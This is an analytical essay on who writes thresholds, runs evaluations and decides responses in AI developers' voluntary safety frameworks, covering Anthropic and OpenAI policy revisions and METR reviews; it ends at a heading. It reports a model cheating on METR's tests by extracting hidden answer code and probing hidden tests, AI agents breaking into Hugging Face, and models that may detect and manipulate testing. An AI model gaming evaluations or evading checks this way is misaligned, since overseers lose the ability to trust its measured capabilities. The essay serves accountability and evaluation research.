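# Who sets the thresholds, runs the tests and decides the response: separation of roles in AI developers' voluntary safety frameworks

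## The roles in a safety framework and the case for separating them

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out which abilities of its models would be dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if a test finds one. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The frameworks address severe dangers. Most cover help with biological or chemical weapons and with cyberattacks, and many also cover AI that automates AI research. Companies name these documents differently (Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework), but their main parts are much the same. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the company has committed to strengthen its protections or halt. A capability evaluation tests whether a model has reached that level.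 Safeguards are the protections, such as refusals, monitoring, restricted access and security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. The response is whatever the developer does after finding that a model has reached a threshold, which may be to add safeguards, restrict access, delay, pause or go ahead.

In most frameworks, a single company fills nearly all the roles. It writes the threshold, runs the evaluation, interprets the result and chooses the response.

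### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first voluntary safety framework on 19 September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company said the policy's most notable part was a commitment to pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever its models' abilities outran its safety procedures. The idea for such a framework came from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and was then called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's policy, asked for limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Under accountability, METR wanted outsiders to be able to verify that a company was keeping its commitments, or notice if it wasn't. METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It reworded that passage a month later, after readers worried that it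 was offering such policies as a substitute for regulation.

On 27 October 2023, just before the first AI Safety Summit, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a collection of practices then in circulation, none of which it mandated. The document described how companies could set risk thresholds, commit in advance to the mitigations each threshold would trigger, and prepare to pause if the mitigations weren't ready. It also suggested internal checks and balances, including a "thoughtful separation of roles within risk management".

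The idea became something like an industry norm at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where 16 companies signed up, as the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company sets thresholds for intolerable risk, assesses whether its models have breached them, and promises not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below them. Home governments give input on the thresholds "as appropriate". The governments at Seoul also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which would have meant that companies no longer set all the thresholds themselves.

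Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve frameworks included some form of accountability. Nine had capability thresholds, eight had conditions for halting development, and seven addressed how hard testers should try to bring out a model's full ability. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six other signatories that had produced no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

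### One model and four roles

Suppose a developer has just trained a new model and has a two-year-old safety framework. Under its biological weapons threshold, the company must add strong safeguards before releasing any model that gives "significant help" to someone with only a basic science degree. A policy team wrote that phrase and chose what counts as help and what to compare it with. Those choices determine how easily any later model will cross the threshold.

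A different team then runs the test. It recruits forty volunteers with basic degrees and asks them to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles the dangerous one, half of them with the model and half with only a search engine. The volunteers with the model get 46% of the steps right and the others 31%. Beforehand, the team had to settle on its elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra training or more attempts. With less effort, the gap might have been five percentage points instead of fifteen. Somebody must now decide whether fifteen points is "significant help", because the framework doesn't set a number. One colleague notes that the trial was small and had a wide margin of error, while another suspects that better prompts would have widened the gap.

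If they conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, senior managers choose the response. The managers might launch the model with filters on biology questions, sell it only to vetted laboratories, wait two months or drop the release. Finally, someone should confirm that the testers had the version that went on sale, that the filters were running on launch day, and that the published summary matches the files.

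A safety framework involves four roles: writing, testing, deciding and checking. Writing means setting the threshold and its accompanying safeguards. Testing includes both running the evaluation and interpreting the results, since the same people usually do both. Deciding means choosing the response, and checking means confirming that the company did what its framework requires. Under the Seoul text, the developer writes, tests and decides, and need only explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its adherence to its framework.

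### What accountants do about it

If one bookkeeper at a small firm enters suppliers' invoices, pays them and checks the books against the bank statement, she could invent a supplier, pay herself and mark the payment as correct. The usual remedy is separation of duties, in which a colleague does the bank check, so that theft takes two people. This also catches innocent mistakes. A bookkeeper who typed 5,400 for 4,500 will tend to miss the error later because she is checking her own work. Auditors call this self-review and treat it as a threat to judgement even when the reviewer is honest.

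Three quite different things could go wrong with the imaginary model, and separating the roles helps more with some than with others.

One risk is deliberate misreporting. For example, a manager who knows that the model crossed the threshold might publish a summary that omits the worst result. A checker who can open the raw files and does not answer to that manager will find the omission.

Motivated judgement by honest people is harder to catch. Suppose the launch is three weeks away, 46% looks high, and someone points out that the graders were generous with half-right answers. The team regrades more strictly and the gap shrinks to nine points. Strict grading may well be the better method, but nobody would have proposed it if the gap had been nine points at first. The files contain nothing false, so inspecting them is not enough to reveal the bias. An interpreter with no stake in the launch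 would help, as would a grading rule that the team fixed before it saw the data. The UK government recommended something close to such a rule when it called for thresholds tied to observations so specific that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. It also conceded that the science was too young to supply a set of observations that would reliably catch every identified risk.

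A developer and an outside evaluator can also share blind spots. If a model is dangerous only when connected to other software, and nobody in the field has built a test for that, an evaluator trained at the same few organisations as the developer's staff will run the same tests and report the same reassuring result. Two reviewers who each miss one problem in five will both miss only one in twenty-five if their errors are independent, but still one in five if they overlook the same problems. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, and a model that could do that might fool every tester who relied on the same sort of test. Avoiding shared blind spots takes variety in methods and people, which a second organisation may or may not bring.

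### Reasons to keep the roles together

Developers have good practical reasons to hold several roles at once. The people who trained a model know what went into it and where it behaves oddly. Victoria Westerhoff leads the Microsoft team that attacks the company's own AI systems to find their flaws. She told a workshop in October 2024 that knowing a product well helps in understanding its potential harms (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024).

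A thorough test also needs extensive access. The UK government's list for outside evaluators included versions of the model without safety mitigations, the ability to fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples), related models, internal metrics and, where possible, every component of the deployed system. A company can give its own staff all this without a contract, but sharing much of it outside the company creates security risks. The same paper warned that letting evaluators download a model onto their own hardware raises the chance of theft or leaks, and that some tests touching on national security may need officials with clearance. Even findings about how to draw dangerous knowledge out of a model are risky to share.

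Outside testing can also be too slow. Developers test at checkpoints during training, and a bad result may be a reason to stop the run that day. An outside tester that needs six weeks would report too late. METR argued for voluntary policies in 2023 partly because companies could adopt them quickly, find out what worked, and give regulators something to build on.

I think many developers would agree that the most important argument against separating the roles is that the science is immature. The UK government noted that no accepted evaluation method existed for many relevant properties of models. A footnote in the March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) adds that there is no consensus on what an "acceptable level" of risk is, and participants in the discussions behind *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* attributed the variety of company thresholds to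 uncertainty about how to model risk. If nobody knows the right test, a separate body with a fixed rulebook may lock in a bad one. When the people who write the thresholds work closely with the testers, they quickly learn that nobody can measure "significant help", and they can revise the phrase.

Separating the roles can also make it harder to assign blame for a failure. If an outsider tests and a committee decides, each can claim to have relied on the other, whereas a company that does everything itself is solely responsible.

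### Reasons to split them

Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, said at the same workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". She argued that this can bias the evaluations and limit how far anyone can standardise them or generalise from them. Developers have an incentive to avoid a positive result because it brings them delay and expense, while the harm that the threshold is meant to prevent would fall largely on other people. Competition from rivals who are about to launch adds to the pressure at every step. Without doing anything they would be ashamed of, a developer's staff may set a threshold slightly too loosely, put slightly too little effort into elicitation and interpret a borderline result slightly too favourably. The developer may then release the model with weaker safeguards than the framework's readers expected.

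*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve frameworks, found commitments so vague that it was difficult to determine whether companies had kept them. Even a company that does everything properly therefore has trouble proving it. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54% on the assessment's scale, three times the median of about 18%. These scores measure what companies wrote, not how they behaved. They still count against the argument from immature science, because much of the gap between 18% and 54% consists of practices that at least one competitor has already included in its framework.

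Who reads a test result hardly matters when a clear number can be compared with a clear threshold, but it matters a great deal when the result needs interpreting. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It asks instead for strong arguments that a system is safe. Because one party's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's, it concludes that third parties should ultimately determine which arguments are adequate. Anthropic therefore accepts the case for separation in principle, though as a recommendation for the whole industry and mostly as a future step.

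Much of the disagreement goes away when each role is considered separately. Expertise, access and security are reasons to keep much of the testing close to the developer. Speed is a reason to let the company decide the response, at least in the middle of a training run. These are weak reasons to keep checking inside the company, since a checker mostly reads records after the event and seldom needs a copy of the weights. The case for having the developer write the thresholds is mixed. Describing a dangerous ability takes technical knowledge, but developers have no special standing to decide how much risk the public should bear, which is not a technical question.

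Separation also comes in degrees. Dividing the roles between two teams under different managers may be enough to catch a mistyped result or an unrecorded test, but both teams still work for the same company and share its interest in the launch.

### What "voluntary" means

A company can amend or abandon a voluntary commitment, and the Seoul text allows this if the company gives its reasons publicly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and the February 2026 rewrite removed the unconditional promise to pause. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Anthropic argued that if only careful developers pause, those with the weakest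 protections set the pace. METR had anticipated this in 2023 and proposed an escape clause requiring a company that went ahead to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow in practice, but feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that people can only trust the company, since it can change the policy's contents whenever it likes.

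The same freedom allows a company to be more cautious. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace. The company decides how long such a pause lasts, unless a law or contract requires otherwise.

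Law has begun to narrow this freedom. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A developer that ignored its own published threshold would therefore be breaking the law, although it would still write the threshold itself. The legally binding text may not be the one that outsiders know best. Anthropic, for example, handles the bill's definitions of catastrophic risk in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

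## Who writes the capability thresholds and who can change them

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety framework, propose changes to it. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to hold the company to its public mission. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, gives the trust no veto over amendments and does not require the company to notify anyone in advance. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the differences, so outsiders may first see a new threshold on the day it starts to apply.

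The trust can only advise on the thresholds, but it has firmer powers over other matters. Since April 2026, Anthropic has needed the trust's approval to appoint outside reviewers. The trust and the board must also both approve any risk report that relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models. The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes amendments, interprets the policy and approves decisions to develop or deploy models, so one person can settle a doubtful case by interpretation, without an amendment.

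OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025. On 18 August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the document, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Early tests also suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Its announcement, *Path to Astra*, still linked to the April 2025 framework.

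In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described stricter reviews at each stage of a model's development. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the company's determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Both bodies are part of OpenAI's structure.

### A threshold in words and a threshold in numbers

Anthropic's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons covers AI that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons of catastrophic potential. The policy gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background, but it does not define "significantly help" or specify a baseline for comparison. A new model that looks very helpful compared with a search engine will look less helpful compared with last year's models, which anyone can already use. A tester who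 updates the baseline every year might never find a significant difference.

Anthropic dealt with this problem in its higher threshold, which covers novel weapons, by setting the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. It also explained that the team using the model might have millions of dollars and include recent PhDs, and that the weapon would have to be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Somebody must still judge whether the model can "functionally substitute" for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and no responsible experiment would complete such a project.

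OpenAI's Critical threshold is similar. One way for a model to reach it is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws, without human help, in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI decides how many systems that requires.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes two numbers, which should leave less room for interpretation. The company considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if automation appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling means fitting two ordinary years of progress into one. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

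Applying that number requires choosing a measure of capability and a baseline. Under the policy, the doubling must hold against both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. Anthropic may also count a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed.

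In 2026 the measured acceleration was very close to the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report put it at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR, which had access to the private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

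A broader METR investigation estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The interval includes 2, so the estimate doesn't settle whether the rate has at least doubled. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the study alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had apparently already crossed the threshold.

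On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing. It based this on its expectations for later models and on how fast it was advancing overall, not on anything it had seen in its current models. A day earlier, it had said in the system card (the published test report) for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. He adds that Anthropic does not identify the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expects from them, and that its redactions prevented METR from publishing some of the forecasts. The public therefore knows the threshold's number and Anthropic's verdict, but has too little evidence to check the verdict.

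If Anthropic judges that a model is over this threshold, it must obtain an external review of any heavily redacted risk report covering that model. Otherwise, it must do so only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks. In this case Anthropic gave METR access before making that judgement, which counts in its favour, but a less willing company could use the same wording to delay external review unless its trustees asked for one.

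### The case for frequent revision

Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, explained the reasoning behind such policies in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He argued that early commitments should be provisional and that companies should revise them often. Anthropic's experience with "double the rate" supports him, because the company discovered much of what was wrong with its wording by trying to apply it. A company that could never revise its first draft would also have good reason to write something vague.

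Critics object that companies are unfairly changing the standards they set for themselves. A promise is most useful when it is hard to keep, and a developer that controls its own framework can amend the promise at exactly that point. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky's argument doesn't really answer this objection, because a reader who knows that a commitment is provisional still needs some way to tell whether a change is an improvement or an excuse.

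The timing of an amendment is some evidence of why a company made it, but less than it seems, because leading developers release models so often that almost any amendment will fall close to a release. Test results the company already had are stronger evidence if they suggested that the old clause was about to restrict it.

The published reason for a change also matters, especially if it cites something the company learned and outsiders could dispute it on the evidence. Honest learning should sometimes make a rule stricter, so a long run of relaxations is suspicious even if each has a decent explanation. The last test is whether someone who gains nothing from the launch had the power to refuse the change. This test would be the most reliable, but companies have let people apply it least often.

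### Anthropic's first rewrite, October 2024

Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 15 October 2024, a week before it released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The original policy had required stronger protections for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a checkpoint that would only prompt further testing. Anthropic said these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not require the stronger protections.

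The company also lengthened the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six. It dropped a rule that testers should spend 1% of a model's computing budget on elicitation, and another that required a sixfold safety margin for growth between tests. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) admits that it fell short of several of the old rules. It finished its latest evaluations three days late, some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, and those in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin.

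Anthropic seems to have rewritten its rules because of what it learned, not for convenience, though a critic could say that it broke the rules and then deleted them. The company disclosed its failures voluntarily, and a three-day delay is minor. It also gave specific explanations, for example that frequent deadlines had left less time to improve the tests and that nobody could yet predict the safety margin with confidence. The rewrite also added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development.

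A more serious loss was that Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance and instead asked for an argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. It reasoned that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. That is probably true, but choosing the tests in advance had also protected the company from choosing them, even in good faith, to suit the result.

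### OpenAI's rival-release clause, April 2025

OpenAI published version 2 of its framework the day before it released its o3 model. The company had previously said that it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new text it would consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that safety would depend increasingly on having the right safeguards as models became more capable. This is reasonable, since a model that is dangerous without filters may be fairly safe with them. The change also shifted the question from what a model can do to how well its safeguards work, which is harder for outsiders to check.

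According to The Decoder, the same version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk did not increase. Fortune reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The logic is that an attacker who can already get help from one model gains little from a second.

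OpenAI would have to judge how dangerous the rival's model was and how much danger its own would add, and it would know much less about the first than the second. If several developers had such a clause, a single careless release could also lead them all, one after another, to loosen their requirements, and each could truthfully say that it had only responded to the market. OpenAI's clause is in the version that the company was still citing on 1 September 2026, so it stands unless the rewrite removes it.

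Version 2 also dropped persuasion from the list of dangers with formal thresholds. Version 1 had classed a model as Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and said it would rely on its terms of service, limits on political use and monitoring. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepted that society would have to deal with much of the problem but did not think this relieved OpenAI of its share.

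Part of the subject has since returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet specific regulatory obligations, which includes "harmful manipulation" as one of its risk tiers. Documents written for regulators are not always stricter than voluntary ones. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complains that the company's compliance framework is weaker than its voluntary policy and contains no binding rules on how the company uses models internally.

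### A footnote in May 2025

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a package of protections against misuse and theft. Its security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government, from the threats it covered. On 14 May 2025, in version 2.2 of its safety framework, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it switched on ASL-3, so it had relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it.

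Anthropic called the change minor and gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The biological threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the model's refusals across the board, than from an employee stealing the weights, which few employees could do anyway. For automated AI research, its main worry was sabotage by the AI itself inside the company, which doesn't require stolen weights.

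These are reasonable arguments, and outsiders can dispute them. One objection is that a thief who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. The published reasoning is the only point in the amendment's favor. Anthropic may have been right about insiders, but it was a poor decision to loosen the requirement in the week before a launch and without outside consent.

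### The pledge to pause, February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The commitment did not depend on what anyone else did.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. The judgement had become more subjective than the company wanted. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0.

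The current policy commits Anthropic to delay only in certain competitive situations. If it has, or will soon have, a model over the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and delay until it can. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, whereas OpenAI's rival-release clause depends on a public event. If there is strong evidence that all competitors at that level have strong protections, Anthropic must match them or wait. In the ordinary case, where several companies are close together and some are careless, it has no duty to delay, though it says it would strongly consider pausing anyway.

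Karnofsky's case for iteration supports rewriting a threshold that nobody can measure or a list of protections that has gone out of date, and Anthropic did some of that in version 3.0. The case is weakest for dropping the pledge to pause, which Anthropic did because it feared having to pause alone, a situation it conceded had not yet arisen. To its credit, it changed the promise openly and before breaking it, and it took on new duties to publish risk reports every three to six months and to set public safety goals. The policy is now stricter about disclosure but looser about stopping, and better reporting does little for anyone who had relied on the company to stop.

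### One threshold, two redefinitions

Anthropic then amended the automated-research threshold twice in just over four months. Version 3.0 had referred to compressing two years of AI progress between 2018 and 2024 into one year. Some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity. On 2 April, Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that it meant doubling progress in AI capabilities.

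The company called this a clarification, and it probably was one, but the two readings set very different thresholds. The Indian Express reported that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model later told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. These were informal estimates from Slack polls and interviews, and people may judge their own output poorly. Even so, a threshold of doubled productivity would have been far easier to cross than the one Anthropic kept.

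Version 3.4 followed on 8 July. Anthropic had been discussing whether the threshold would be crossed if overall progress stayed level or slowed but would have been far slower without AI, and it decided that it would not. Suppose a company's models have been gaining 10 points a year on some scale. They still gain 10 with AI's help but would now gain only 4 without it. AI has made progress two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise have been, but the threshold is not met because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which each gain speeds up the next, and that a level trend might stay level.

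The reason is coherent, but the change narrowed the threshold a week before 15 July, when METR thinks Anthropic's models may already have crossed it. If Anthropic made the change for convenience, the benefit was brief, because it declared the threshold met in November even under the narrower wording. But by then it had dropped its pledge to pause, and crossing the threshold had lighter consequences, mainly security projects, closer monitoring, published reports and external review.

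### Rules made in an emergency

OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework in 2026 after a bad test result and a serious incident, and its first steps were cautious. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. According to The Next Web, it also made a new form of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* observed that it was still unclear whether the next framework would make these emergency measures permanent.

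Anthropic has also made rules quickly. On 30 November Amodei announced in an essay that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). The same essay recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic may lengthen its own period over time, and Amodei argued that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately working on its successor. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes the company's voluntary measures as first steps that it hopes to formalise. Until Anthropic writes the waiting period into its policy, it could shorten the period without the board's approval or an entry in the changelog.

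## Who runs the evaluations and judges the result

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 mostly in-house before releasing it in February 2026. Three of its teams measured the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and AI research, and wrote a report on their findings. A fourth team criticised the report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then judged which thresholds the model had crossed. Anthropic described the process in the model's system card and admitted to many doubts there.

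In an evaluation like this, the testers choose the tasks, the model version and the elicitation method, then score the results, compare the scores with the threshold and write a judgement. Every step involves discretion, so a tester who hoped for a release could favour that outcome each time without recording a false number.

### From the tasks to the judgement

A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to choose tasks the model will probably fail, because failure counts as evidence of safety. Opus 4.6 passed most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, and the company concluded that these tests could no longer help to rule out that a model had reached its research threshold. It said it would discontinue one set of them and probably the rest. This is reasonable, since a test that every new model passes can't show how far a model's abilities exceed what the test requires.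 But if testers retire the tasks a model passes, the remaining evidence consists of the tasks it still fails and people's opinions of it.

The biology results also depended on which tasks Anthropic weighted most. Opus 4.6 scored 48% on a multiple-choice virology test, against an average of 22% for experts. It scored 60% on a set of questions about creative biology, while biology PhDs who tried some of them had scored 14%. Anthropic gave more weight to trials in which people wrote laboratory protocols with the model's help, because those protocols still contained errors that would have made them fail. The company chose this weighting itself, probably correctly, since answering questions is very different from making a virus.

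The next decision is which version of the model to test. Training produces a series of snapshots, and developers can also make "helpful-only" versions without the training that teaches a model to refuse. Evaluators who test only the version meant for release may mistake a refusal for an inability, and those short of time may test an early snapshot without repeating the tests on the final one. Anthropic took the cautious option of testing several snapshots, both with and without refusal training, and counting the highest score.

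Elicitation takes time and skilled staff, so a launch date puts testers under pressure to stop early. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model had to rewrite low-level code to run faster. Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster with the company's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its attempts) and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about eight hours to make the code 200 times faster and about forty hours to make it 300 times faster. Depending on the scaffold, the same model's result was therefore either just below what an expert would achieve in a working day or well above what one would achieve in a working week.

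Trials with human volunteers have the same problem. Anthropic asked PhD-level experts to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Deloitte designed the trial and the marking scheme. The experts' protocols averaged 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18 with Opus 4.6, and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. This made the newer model look less dangerous, but its group had three days and the earlier group had four. Anthropic acknowledged that the shorter time might explain some of the difference.

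Testers must decide how strictly to score attempts and how to treat those that broke the rules. Testers who want the model released have a reason to score strictly, because strict scoring makes the model appear less capable while also sounding rigorous.

The tester then compares the score with a threshold, often a number the company has set for that test. In earlier rounds of the virology trial, Anthropic had said that an average below 4.5 critical failures would be an important sign of growing ability. For Opus 4.6 it lowered the figure to 1.8, saying that further analysis and expert advice had shown this to be closer to the obstacles people would meet in a laboratory. The change did not affect the result for Opus 4.6, which was above both figures, but a later model that averaged three failures would fall below the old threshold and not the new one.

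Finally, somebody has to draw a conclusion from mixed results. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard software problems, just under the pass mark of 22.5. On a set of small research tasks it scored 0.61, just over the level of 0.6 below which Anthropic would have confidently ruled out the model having reached its research threshold. A writer hoping for a favourable conclusion can treat the first result as reassuring and the second as a reason to look more closely. How Anthropic describes the threshold also matters. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* complains that, in a later system card, Anthropic called a change to its novel-weapons threshold a clarification, although the policy itself labelled it a revision. He thinks the change made the threshold strictly harder to reach.

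### What free choice does to the error rate

Suppose a model is dangerous and a tester has five defensible ways to analyse a trial of it. The analyses might differ in how strictly the graders mark or in which volunteers the tester excludes. Each analysis has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing the model. A tester who commits to one analysis beforehand will clear the model 10% of the time.

Now suppose that she wants the model to pass, and that she may look at all five results and report whichever she finds most convincing. She will have no passing result to report only if all five analyses correctly show the danger. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one analysis clears the model is about 41%. Being free to choose among five respectable analyses has roughly quadrupled the error rate, from 10% to 41%.

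She can do this without intending to, by rechecking alarming results and accepting reassuring ones. In practice, five analyses of the same data will share some of their errors, so the true figure would probably be between 10% and 41%.

Fixing the analysis in advance removes the extra 31 percentage points, because only one result can then count. It leaves the original 10% and doesn't help if the chosen analysis is bad.

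A company could instead treat the model as dangerous if any of the five analyses indicates danger. A dangerous model would then go undetected only if all five missed it, which has a probability of one in 100,000 if the errors are independent. But if each analysis also has a 10% chance of flagging a safe model, the company would wrongly flag 41% of its safe models. Anthropic's practice of counting the highest score from any snapshot is similarly cautious, and the false alarms explain why a developer might not want to apply such a rule everywhere.

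Anthropic fixed its criteria in advance for one of the Opus 4.6 trials. It divided twenty molecular biology PhDs into a group with the model and a group with only the internet, and gave them up to 20 hours over three days to design novel biological workflows. Anthropic would consider the result worrying only if the groups differed significantly and at least some participants fully succeeded. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but the graders did not broadly judge any single plan as highly creative or likely to work. Without a prior rule, a tester could have cited the doubled score as grounds for concern or the lack of a complete success as grounds for reassurance. Setting the rule in advance prevented that choice, although requiring both conditions made an alarm less likely from the start.

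### Scoring a model that cheats

An outside evaluator faces the same choices, as METR (2026) found in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of work for a skilled human, that a model can complete half the time. The model repeatedly cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same set-up.

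METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks and raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

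There are good reasons for each treatment. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, but finding the weak point in a test is also an ability, and a worrying one. METR had no model to sell, so the spread in results shows that scoring matters a great deal even without a commercial motive. A developer that hoped to release the model would have had a strong reason to prefer 11.3 hours. METR's protection was that it already had a standard rule and published the alternatives alongside the result.

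METR considered none of the three numbers robust, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had measured itself and given to METR.

### A survey of sixteen colleagues

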